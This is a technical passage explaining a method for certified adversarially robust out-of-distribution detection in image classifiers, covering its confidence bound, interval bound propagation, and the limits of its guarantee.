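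A proof can settle such doubts for the inputs that it covers. Meinke, Bitterwolf and Hein (2022), in *Provably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data (Almost) for Free*, combine an ordinary classifier with a small discriminator that estimates the probability q(x) that an image is normal. With K classes and class probabilities c_k(x) from the classifier, the combined output is

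$$p_k(x)=q(x)\,c_k(x)+\frac{1-q(x)}{K}$$

No c_k can exceed 1, so the confidence is at most q + (1 − q)/K. If q provably stays below 0.1 for every permitted change to an OOD image, the confidence with ten classes stays below 0.19, whatever the attack does to the classifier.

Interval bound propagation obtains the proof by calculating, for each unit in the discriminator, a range that contains every value the unit can take when the pixels vary within the limit. These ranges are often wider than necessary. For example, if two units always equal each other and lie between −0.1 and 0.1, their difference is always zero, but the calculation treats them as independent and gives a range from −0.2 to 0.2. This excess grows from layer to layer, so the discriminator has to be simple and specially trained.

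The classifier does not need a proof, so it keeps nearly all of its accuracy, which explains the "almost for free" in the title. But the guaranteed AUROC is much lower than the AUROC measured on unaltered images, because it is calculated from the worst value in each range.

The guarantee also limits only how confident the model can become on an altered OOD image, so an attacker may still lower its confidence on normal images and cause false alarms. The 1-Lipschitz score of Béthune and colleagues limits changes in both directions. A low bound on a test set of house numbers does not imply a low bound on other OOD images. If the discriminator gives an unaltered anomaly a high q, no low bound can be certified for it, and the attacker does not need to change it.
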